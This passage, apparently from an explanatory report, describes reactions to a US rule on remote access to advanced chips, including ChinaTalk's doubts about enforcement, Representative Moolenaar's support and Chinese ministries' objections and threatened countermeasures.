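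ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a step towards closing loopholes. The Chinese government objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule economic coercion on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported the same day that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the US persisted.
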